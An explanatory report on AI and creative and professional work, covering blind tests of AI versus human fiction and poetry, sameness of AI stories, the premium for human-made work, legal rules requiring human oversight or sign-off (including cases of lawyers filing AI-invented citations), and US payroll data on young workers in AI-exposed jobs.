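Stories can't be tested the way code can. The nearest substitute is a blind comparison, in which people judge work by humans and by AI without knowing which is which. In these comparisons, general readers tend to like short pieces by AI at least as much as pieces by people. Trained writers dislike an ordinary chatbot's writing but like the work of a model trained on one author's books. AI's stories are also more alike than people's, so a person choosing among them has less variety to choose from.

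### Trained writers against AI

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is one of the most detailed comparisons of human and AI writing. The researchers hired 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to imitate well-known authors, paying $75 for each passage of up to 450 words. The 50 authors included Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. For each passage, the writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

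For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the author's complete works except the passages that the writers had to imitate. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the model to turn the description back into the author's words.

The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. Each judge saw a human passage next to an AI one and chose either the better written of the two or the one closer to the author's real style.

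| Judges and question | Chose prompted AI | Chose fine-tuned AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| Trained writers, style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers, quality | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |
| General readers, style | 51% (1.06, could be chance) | 80% (16.65) |

The figures in brackets are the study's odds ratios, and the percentages for prompted AI follow from them. The gap looks larger in the ratios than in the percentages because each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If 74% of choices go to AI, the odds are about 2.8 for the AI passage and 0.35 for the human one, giving a ratio of about 8.

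### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that trained writers recognise and dislike. A program that detects AI writing flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more machine-like the detector rated a prompted passage, the less often trained writers chose it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers cared much less about how machine-like a passage was.

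The author's books mattered, since 20 samples in a prompt did not have the same effect as fine-tuning on the books. But fine-tuning worked about as well for authors who had written little as for those who had written a lot. A plausible explanation is that the model could already write well and needed only enough of a human author's prose to replace its chatbot style with that author's voice.

The study tested only part of a creator's work. The instructions for each passage came from something the imitated author had written, so neither the writers nor the AI had to think of a scene worth writing. The writers also had to imitate someone else, and might have done better in their own voices. The prompted and fine-tuned AI passages differed in more than training, since the prompted ones covered all 50 authors and three models, while the fine-tuned ones covered 30 authors and one model.

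These models are all old now, but a test of Korean poetry with the newer GPT-5.2 had a similar result. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five people who had majored in Korean literature ranked sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human work. Of the 120 points each judge gave out, an average of 48.8 went to the human poems, 26.2 to the AI's ordinary poems, and 45.0 to poems the AI wrote with guidance on measurable features of form. The scores for the human and guided poems were too close to tell apart.

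### Other blind tests

Deena Weisberg of Villanova University and her colleagues tested ordinary readers on six short stories, three written by people and three that AI produced from those originals, according to *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 新京报. When the 1,682 participants did not know the author, they rated the AI stories as better and more engaging, according to Darth Sahara's *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (2026) on a Russian technology site. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) adds that people were not good at telling the AI stories from the human ones. With only three human stories, the result could depend a lot on which three the researchers picked.

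The New York Times ran a much larger but looser test in March 2026. More than 86,000 readers took its quiz, and 54% preferred the AI passages. However, Claude had chosen the human passages, and in *AI or Humans?* the blogger mleddy (2026) thought some of them were not especially good. FlowingData (2026) pointed out that short, isolated passages don't have to stay coherent for long, which probably helps AI.

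*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) compared AI stories with stronger human work, ten winning stories of about 500 words each from a flash-fiction competition. GPT-4o summarised the premise of each story, then wrote a new story from the summary alone. In one of the originals, a drunk man stands in a children's playground screaming for his missing daughter. The AI's version ends with a bereaved father who might honour his daughter's memory by trying to change. The readers, who did not know which stories were by AI, generally enjoyed the AI ones more.

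Klinge and colleagues argue that such stories are kitsch, meaning competent, conventional and reliant on stock emotions. Whether readers agreed depended on how they understood the word. Those who thought kitsch meant emotionally charged picked the AI story as kitschier in 85% of their judgements, compared with only 32% for those who thought it meant bad art. Readers could evidently find a story sentimental and still enjoy it.

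Most tests of AI poetry ask people to guess whether a person or a machine wrote a poem, which reveals little about its quality. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 readers labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the machine's as human. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people who knew English poetry correctly identified 45% of AI poems and 43% of human ones, slightly worse than chance. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which non-experts did similarly with poems by GPT-3.5, guessing correctly 46.6% of the time.

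AI is now better than most people at telling AI work from human work. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) describes a fable that a person wrote from an AI's ideas. A model correctly identified the source of both the ideas and the prose. It cited the stock plot and closing moral as signs of AI, and the unidiomatic phrase "mistook greatness with size" as a sign of a human writer.

### Novels, pictures, music and advertising

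AI does worse at longer fiction. Elkins (2026), in *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, argues that a plot has to surprise readers as it happens and seem inevitable afterwards. Darcy's letter in *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, shocks Elizabeth, but Austen has been planting clues about Wickham all along. A model that writes from beginning to end in one pass has trouble arranging this over a whole book. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model writing couplets chose possible rhymes before starting a line, but that is planning only a line or two ahead.

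Elkins avoids calling this a permanent limit. Her group's early results on complete AI novels suggest that the same model writes very different fiction depending on how people prompt it and organise the work. An outline and several rounds of revision may fix some of the problems in a single-pass draft.

AI pictures and music are common. According to 2025 figures cited by Klinge and colleagues, AI had made half of the photos on the picture library Adobe Stock and 28% of new music on the streaming service Deezer. These figures count uploads, so they don't show whether people like the work. On the Remote Labor Index, AI had early successes with logos and sound effects, but its animation was still not good enough to sell in July 2026. In advertising, consultants planning a shoe launch did better with GPT-4, but the experiment did not test AI alone.

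### Good alone, alike together

In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which some people received story ideas from AI. Judges found their stories more creative and better written than those of people who worked alone, but the stories were also more similar to each other. Those models are long out of date, and newer ones may not have the same effect.

AI's own stories are still alike. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by people on Reddit with stories by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Judges read one story and decided which of two others, written from the same prompt, had the more similar narrative. When the first story was by AI and the choice was between a different model's story and a person's, they picked the other model's 91% of the time. Even when the first story was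 by a person, they picked an AI story over another person's in 73% of judgements, though there were only 11 such comparisons.

This last result is what would happen if AI wrote something close to the average story. Suppose each human story is a point on a map, scattered at random around a centre. The average squared distance between two human stories is then twice the average squared distance from a human story to the centre. So a story at the centre is, on average, more like people's stories than those stories are like each other. Such a story may also please many readers, which would help explain how AI can win blind comparisons and still be repetitive.

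Answers from different companies' models have also become more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave 68 models from March 2023 to July 2026 the same open-ended prompts and measured how far apart their answers were in meaning. When the task was to think of original uses for everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On a broader set of real users' requests, it fell only from 0.34 to 0.32. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that models are becoming less creative, but they measured only similarity, and models' ideas can improve while becoming more alike.

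Users can't easily fix this with better prompts. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that neither telling models what to avoid nor making their word choices more random helped much. In *IDEAFix* (2026), better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models still favoured digital and technological solutions.

People who use AI can also become more alike, depending on what they use it for. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked alone, some received ideas from AI, and some thought of their own metaphor and had AI help explain it. The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the others in its group.

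| Writers | No AI | Ideas from AI | Own ideas, explained with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Writers who kept the creator's role stayed about as varied as those without AI, although their explanations became more similar in style. Dong and Yakura also used models to simulate each participant from details such as age, education and first language. The most varied simulated group had only 75% of the variety of the people who wrote without AI.

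Individual writers still have a reason to use AI's ideas, because doing so generally raised the ratings of their metaphors, but readers get less variety. These experiments show how published writing as a whole could converge, but they don't show that it has.

### Choosing among many versions

If AI can produce 20 illustrations for the magazine's article on rents in a few minutes, much of the remaining human work is picking one. A simple formula shows what that choice is worth:

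G = r × σ × m

G is how much better the chosen version is, on average, than one picked at random. r is how closely the chooser's judgement tracks quality, from 0 to 1, and σ is how much the versions vary in quality. m grows slowly with the number of versions, from 1.16 for 5 versions to 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The formula assumes that quality and judgement both follow bell curves.

A good critic with an r of 0.7 who sees 5 versions gains 0.81σ, while a poor one with an r of 0.3 who sees 100 versions gains only 0.75σ, so good judgement can help more than many extra versions. But if the versions vary half as much in quality, the gain halves for both critics. Less variation could therefore make a good critic less useful, unless the critic can also get the AI to try something different.

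Trained writers agree with one another about the quality of writing more than general readers do. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. In quality judgments involving prompted AI, trained writers scored 0.41 and general readers 0.08. With fine-tuned AI, the scores were 0.67 and 0.12. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) found that general readers mostly explained their choices by how clear and easy to follow a passage was, while the writers discussed qualities such as narrative voice and imagery.

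Agreement doesn't prove better judgement, because people with similar training may just share a taste. A magazine editor with the writers' taste would usually turn down prompted AI passages that general readers slightly prefer. Whether that is good selection depends on who the magazine is for. The writers also lost confidence in their taste. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them after revealing that AI had written passages they preferred, and many said they could no longer reliably tell good AI writing from human writing.

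AI judges do not yet seem to be a good replacement for expert critics. In a test reported in *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models* (2025), AI judges rated three models about equally at writing classical Chinese poetry. Two professional scholars thought one model was much better than the others, and on that model's poems the AI judges' scores had no significant correlation with the scholars' scores. The panel was small, though, and the models were from 2025. AI does better when the question is more specific. In Thennal D K and Hatzel's study, GPT-5 agreed with people 81% of the time about which stories were alike, while people agreed with each other 86% of the time.

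A firm can also try to copy one critic's taste. Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief* describes how the media company Every used 30,000 edits by its editor in chief, Kate Lee, to build a copy-editing agent. Dan Shipper, who runs Every, had been trying to do this since GPT-3 and says it has only just started to work. The agent still misses things and improves by learning from Lee's further corrections. Copy-editing also relies more on rules than most kinds of taste do.

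### How writers divide the work

Writers can divide the work with AI in very different ways. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that 491 of the 2,107 entries for Japan's Hoshi prize in 2026 were partly AI-made, and that three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. One winner apparently used it only to name a fictional disease. Another started from ChatGPT's material, then corrected its logic and changed the ending. A third said working with AI felt more like "choosing" than writing.

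Producing many pieces and choosing among them later does not always work. For the 2022 prize, Kamome Ashizawa made 101 stories in three weeks with AI. The one that won an award was mostly Ashizawa's own writing, while the other hundred were mostly machine-generated. This is only one case, and it involved much older models.

*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 professional writers in the United States. The writers used AI most for work outside their expertise and for tasks that were difficult, repetitive or not essential to their role, and least for tasks at which they considered themselves experts.

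| Less effort on | More effort on |
| --- | --- |
| Proofreading and correcting text | Storytelling and persuasive writing |
| Summarising | Developing a brand's voice |
| Skills they had never fully developed | Writing prompts and correcting AI's errors |
| Learning new skills, for some | Making AI text sound human |

The table comes from written comments, so it does not show how common each change was. Some writers gave up skills because clients now wanted fast, formulaic copy. Writers reported putting slightly more effort into their skills than before AI, averaging 4.6 on a seven-point scale. Those who saw AI as a rival reported more of this effort, while seeing it as a collaborator was linked to higher productivity and job satisfaction. The survey measured self-reported effort, which may not reflect how well writers can still write without AI.

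### Does AI need new human work to learn from?

Shipper argues that AI is "trained on the residue of human expertise", so it is good at problems that people have already solved and needs experts for new ones. Klinge and colleagues make a similar argument about art. A model learns to predict which words usually come next, so it favours familiar styles and subjects. Companies then train it further on what users like, which rewards mass appeal. Someone who wanted to sell kitsch in 1900 would not have invented cubism, because it would have confused buyers. People who make kitsch adopt a new style only after artists have made it popular, and on this view AI also depends on artists to do that first.

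The companies' demand for books fits this argument. Elkins describes how Meta trained models on pirated collections even though its staff had called the plan a "medium-high legal risk". But the collections contained more nonfiction than fiction, and they included romance novels as well as books by Nobel Prize winners. Meta may therefore have wanted quantity and variety more than artistic originality.

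The main reply is that a model can also learn from its own best attempts through reinforcement learning. AI has found mathematical proofs that no person had found, so learning from human work doesn't limit a model to what people have already done.

In fiction, though, no checked proof shows which attempts are best, so the filter has to be readers' ratings or an AI judge, and either may prefer familiar work. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a model trained on human feedback produced more similar work. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review, notes that essays written with such models varied less in meaning than essays written with models without this training.

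AI models might be able to filter out their own dullest drafts. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) used 1,389 very short stories to test models at different stages of training. Later training made the models' own writing more predictable, but it barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges. Recognising a new style that readers will take years to like would be much harder than rejecting dull drafts.

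For now, the case that AI needs new human creators is stronger for art than for mathematics. The case that this need will provide work for many creators is much weaker. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, a model could learn an author's voice about as well from a small body of work as from a large one, and the median cost of training a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text was $81.

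## Where do laws and customers insist on a human?

Even when AI does the work just as well, customers may prefer to buy from a person, and laws may require a human. Many people say they value human work more, but participants in two recent experiments with real money did not pay more for it. Legal requirements are firmer than customer preferences, but a single responsible person can often satisfy them, and governments have already relaxed several.

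### The human-made premium

The human-made premium is the extra amount people will pay for something because a person made it, all else being equal. Researchers measure it by giving everyone the same work and telling some that a person made it and others that AI did. Blind tests can't measure the premium because the judges don't know who made what.

PsyPost describes a meta-analysis by De Rooij of experiments published from 2017 to 2024, which found a bias against visual art labelled as AI-made. The bias extended even to how people perceived the art's colour and brightness. It can help human artists. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people gave an artist who had worked with AI more credit if they had first considered art that AI made without help. ECU's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) reports that consumers valued human work more highly.

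To measure what people would pay for a story, Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the researchers told the other half that ChatGPT had. Readers stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. A random draw set the actual price, so nobody could gain by misstating what the ending was worth to them.

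The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, but the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes. Over a third of readers said they would pay more for human writing, but the label made no clear difference even to their offers. The readers were already halfway through the story, so the experiment can't show whether the label would have stopped them from starting it.

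In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market with 1,025 participants. Some redesigned simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, while an AI redesigned games on its own. Buyers could pay up to $1 to play a redesigned game for at least a minute instead of the original. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. Professional designers and other creative workers also did worse than the AI, though both they and the amateurs had expected to beat it.

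Telling buyers who had designed each game did not help the human designers. The AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference that could easily be chance. Saying that the money would go to the human designer didn't help either. But this was a weak test of demand for handmade goods, because the "human" games came from a person working with an AI, and the label said so. Buyers might care more about a novel or an album by someone they admire than about a minute of play designed by a stranger.

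There is some evidence that buyers pay more for unique objects. *What will be scarce?*, an April 2026 essay by Imas, describes an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy instead of one of many added 44% to the value of a human-made print but 21% to the value of an AI-generated one. If the two prints were worth the same when there were many copies, the only copy of the human-made print would be worth 19% more than the only copy of the AI-generated one. Imas suggests that buyers see anything involving AI as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist.

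### Would the premium pay for the work?

A premium protects a job only if it covers the extra cost of employing a person. A buyer will choose the human version if:

V × m > C

V is what the AI version is worth to the buyer, m is the premium as a share of that value, and C is how much more the human version costs.

Suppose the premium is 19%. Someone who values an AI print at $100 will pay at most $19 extra for a human one, which would not cover much of an artist's time. A reader who values an article at $1 will pay only 19 cents extra, but if 100,000 readers do, the magazine has $19,000 to spend on a writer. Premiums would therefore support human work most easily when many people can share the product, but the experiments found no premium for two such products, a story and a computer game.

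Imas argues that demand for people will grow anyway as AI makes everything else cheaper. The argument has three steps:

1. AI lowers the price of standardised goods, so people can afford more.
2. They spend a growing share of their income on things they value partly because a person provides them, such as teaching, care, hospitality and live performance. Imas calls this the relational sector.
3. Automating these services would remove part of what customers want, so spending on them supports jobs.

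The history of farming gives the argument some support. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, compared with less than 2% now. As food became cheaper, people spent more on other things, and workers moved to the industries that made them. Imas cites research by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes. Imas claims only that labour's share of total income will remain substantial, not that it won't fall.

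According to Imas, Starbucks tried to run its stores with fewer workers and more machines, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas for each store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded customers to stay. But a machine-run café could have good seats too, and the extra staff may have helped mainly by shortening the queue. The example shows that a company can cut too many staff, but not how much customers value human contact in itself.

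Imas also points out that relational industries already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. That figure includes cooks and bookkeepers whom customers never meet, as well as many jobs that need little training. A barista, for example, mostly provides human contact, while a therapist also provides expertise. Demand for human workers could therefore keep many people employed without raising the value of expertise.

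A comment under the essay, evidently by the economist Philip Trammell, raises a harder problem. The rich have spent more than the poor on human services since the Dark Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer than people were then. Yet the share of spending that goes to human performers is still close to zero, presumably because inventors kept creating other things to buy. AI could speed this up. A more hopeful sign is that a record 159 million people attended shows run by the concert company Live Nation in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). But the company's worldwide revenue of about $25 billion is less than a tenth of 1% of the US economy, and large audiences don't require many performers, since one band can play to a whole stadium.

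### When buyers can't tell

Sellers can collect the premium for human-made work without employing anyone if they hide their use of AI. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a blog's online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans had made each of 50 pictures. The median participant was right 60% of the time. Participants thought a human had made their own favourite picture 76.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% when other participants judged the same pictures.

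Even among the participants with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite. In every opinion group, at least a third of participants had an AI favourite that they believed was human work. The data can't show whether people liked pictures because they thought a human had made them, or assumed a human had made the pictures they liked. In either case, a seller who falsely claims that a human made a beautiful picture will often be believed.

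Honest artists then need a way to prove that their work is their own, and software can't reliably provide one. In the test of trained writers, nearly all the passages from fine-tuned models got past a program that detects AI writing. A live concert or a fitting with a tailor is much harder to fake.

Buyers may not stick with human-made images even when AI images are labeled. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online image marketplace before and after it allowed AI images, which carried a label. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, their results suggest that AI images are substitutes for human ones.

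### What European law will require of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

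The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were not ready.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a company that supplies a high-risk system must make it possible for the person overseeing it to:

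- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The article does not generally require anyone to approve each decision, so one overseer could be responsible for thousands of decisions a day. But when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement for police and border work.

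Experiments with radiologists show that a checker can easily miss an AI's mistakes or add new ones. An interviewee in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warned that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law relies too much on suppliers to make overseers aware of this bias and does too little about its causes in design and working conditions. It also expects the duty to be hard to enforce. An inspector can confirm that an overseer took a training course, but not how alert they were at the end of a long shift.

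### Signing for the work

Licensed professions keep a person involved in an older way, by making someone answer for the result, and these duties still apply when AI does the work. In the United States, an engineer who seals a set of plans certifies that they prepared the plans or supervised their preparation. A radiologist signs the report on a scan, and a patient harmed by a careless report can sue. A lawyer who signs a filing in federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims.

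Lawyers have tested this rule many times by filing documents that cite cases AI made up. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023, a New York judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and punished two lawyers whose brief cited cases invented by ChatGPT.

Damien Charlotin, the researcher profiled in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It had about 712 decisions in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and more than 2,000 by November 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 confirmed or suspected British cases by October.

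Penalties vary widely:

| Place | What the lawyer did | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Filed documents with false AI citations | The judge ended the case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who found them |
| Ontario | Used citations made up by AI | $31,150 in costs, reportedly a Canadian record |
| Florida | Filed documents with at least 46 AI inventions | A fine and a referral to the state bar |

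The details come from Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) and Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

The output of specialised legal software still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that look up real documents produced false information 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better, and it is easy to automate checking that a case exists, but judging whether the case supports the argument takes legal training.

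### Who owns a picture that AI made?

Copyright law gives companies a different reason to involve a person. In the United States, only a work with a human author can have copyright. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this rule after the Copyright Office refused to register a picture because he had named his AI system as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025. The judges noted that the statute assumes a human author, for example by basing the length of protection on the author's life. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the ruling stands.

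The case did not settle how much a person must contribute when using AI. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users of current systems enough control over the result to make them its authors. A person can still own the parts they created, such as their changes to an AI image or an original arrangement of several images.

If the magazine's editor asks AI for 20 illustrations and picks the best, the editor is not its author under the Office's approach, so a rival could probably copy the picture freely. If an illustrator redraws half of it, the magazine can own the redrawn part. Ownership matters a great deal to a studio that wants to sell toys of a cartoon character for decades, but very little to a magazine that needs a picture for one issue.

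Other countries have different rules. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man owned the copyright in a picture he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, because his choice of prompts and settings reflected his own judgement. A British law of 1988 goes further and protects computer-generated works that have no human author. It treats whoever made the arrangements needed to create the work as the author, though the government has consulted on abolishing this protection.

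### The person who takes the blame

A rule that requires a human may only give a company someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. They did not charge Uber, although federal investigators also criticised the company's approach to safety.

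The writer Cory Doctorow has a similar worry about the work itself. In writing about automation, a "centaur" is a person helped by a machine, like the chess players who used programs. Doctorow's "reverse centaur" is a person made to serve one. He imagines a hospital that fires most of its radiologists and has the rest approve an AI's readings too fast to check them properly. If the AI misses a tumour, the hospital can blame the radiologist who signed. The hospital still needs a licensed doctor but barely uses their expertise.

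The main reply is that blame gives people a reason to check. A lawyer who might lose a licence over an invented case will check that cases exist before citing them. National Magazine (2026) doubts that this is working. Canadian courts and tribunals flagged made-up citations in seven decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in 2026 up to 13 April, a rate of about 180 a year. The magazine complains that every official response has targeted the people who use AI rather than the companies that make it.

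These counts don't show that punishment fails, because AI use has grown too. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates in 2026 used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Also, most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose. To test whether punishment works, we would need to know how many false citations lawyers file per thousand documents they write with AI, before and after courts began to punish them.

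Liability is more likely to improve the work if the person who signs has the time and authority to refuse to sign. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented citations. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility, and the judge fined only the other two. In Doctorow's hospital example, making the employer pay for missed tumours would give it a reason to allow more time for each scan.

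### Where governments have relaxed the requirement

Regulators and legislators have already relaxed some requirements for a person:

| Decision | What no longer needs a person | What protects the public instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US medical regulator, 2018 | Reading eye photographs in screening for diabetic eye disease | Trial evidence of accuracy, and referral of positive cases to a specialist |
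| Utah, January 2026 | Approving repeat prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, in a pilot | Doctors check the first 250 in each class of drug, and insurance covers the AI's mistakes |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Watching the road while an approved car drives itself, once the rules take effect | An authorised company answers for how the car drives |
| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Taking part in many important decisions about individuals, such as on credit | People can ask for a human to review the decision |

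The driving law deals with Elish's objection directly. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat will be immune from prosecution for how it drives, and the authorised company will face the penalties.

Regulators can measure the results of eye screening, repeat prescriptions and driving, so they may let AI do this work alone if it has a good record. A good record is less likely to change the US copyright rule, which depends on who made the work, not on how good it is.

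## What do hiring, pay and freelance data show?

US payrolls show no general loss of jobs to AI, but employers are hiring fewer people in their early twenties for occupations where AI can do much of the work. Experienced employees have mostly kept their jobs, with little change in pay. Freelancers have had less protection. On one large platform, clients now give less weight to a strong record and more to a low price.

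### Fewer first jobs in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by AI exposure and divided them into fifths.

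Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

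Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers who already had exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, as did most other workers. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in technology hiring can't explain it. The gap has also continued since June. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* shows that employment of young workers in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of decline.

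Pay has changed much less than employment. Starting salaries for young workers show no clear relationship with AI exposure. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. These figures leave out bonuses and shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed occupations, and salaries often take years to adjust. Experienced workers have kept their jobs, but there is no sign so far in the pay data that AI has raised the premium for their expertise.

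### Where AI replaces tasks and where it helps

The finding most relevant to human expertise comes from combining the payrolls with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, which show how much of the use in each occupation automates tasks and how much augments a person's work. The table shows how employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 varied with each kind of use, after allowing for the other kind and for total use. Each figure is the percentage-point difference in growth between an occupation with average use of that kind and one a standard deviation above average. "Unclear" marks results that could easily be chance.

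| Age | More automation | More augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6, unclear |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0, unclear |
| 31–34 | −1.7, unclear | +1.4, unclear |
| 35–40 | −1.4, unclear | +0.4, unclear |
| 41–49 | −0.8, unclear | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6, unclear | +1.5, borderline |

Young people's employment has fallen in jobs where AI tends to do the task itself. In jobs where people mostly work with AI, employment is flat or rising, with the clearest gains among workers over 40.

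The evidence for losses is much stronger than the evidence for gains. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated in October 2026, still shows weaker employment where automation makes up a larger share of AI use, but no clear pattern for augmentation. The "automation" and "augmentation" labels also describe how people use one company's model, which is only a rough guide to whether AI makes their skills more valuable.

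Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, but complements tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. In the payroll data, young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the tacit knowledge result holds after the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation.

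### How much of this is AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because exposed occupations employ far more graduates. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates reduces the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 percentage points to 9, which is borderline statistically significant. In a sample of firms that starts in 2021 instead of 2018, the same comparison reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which could be chance.

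The smaller figures are right if something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt young people in graduate jobs. But if AI replaces what people learn at college, adjusting for education also removes some of AI's effect, so the larger figures are closer to the truth.

The gap was also changing before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, when many people could do them from home, and then lost that advantage. For young workers, the relative position of these jobs has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by November 2022, and the other 17 came after that.

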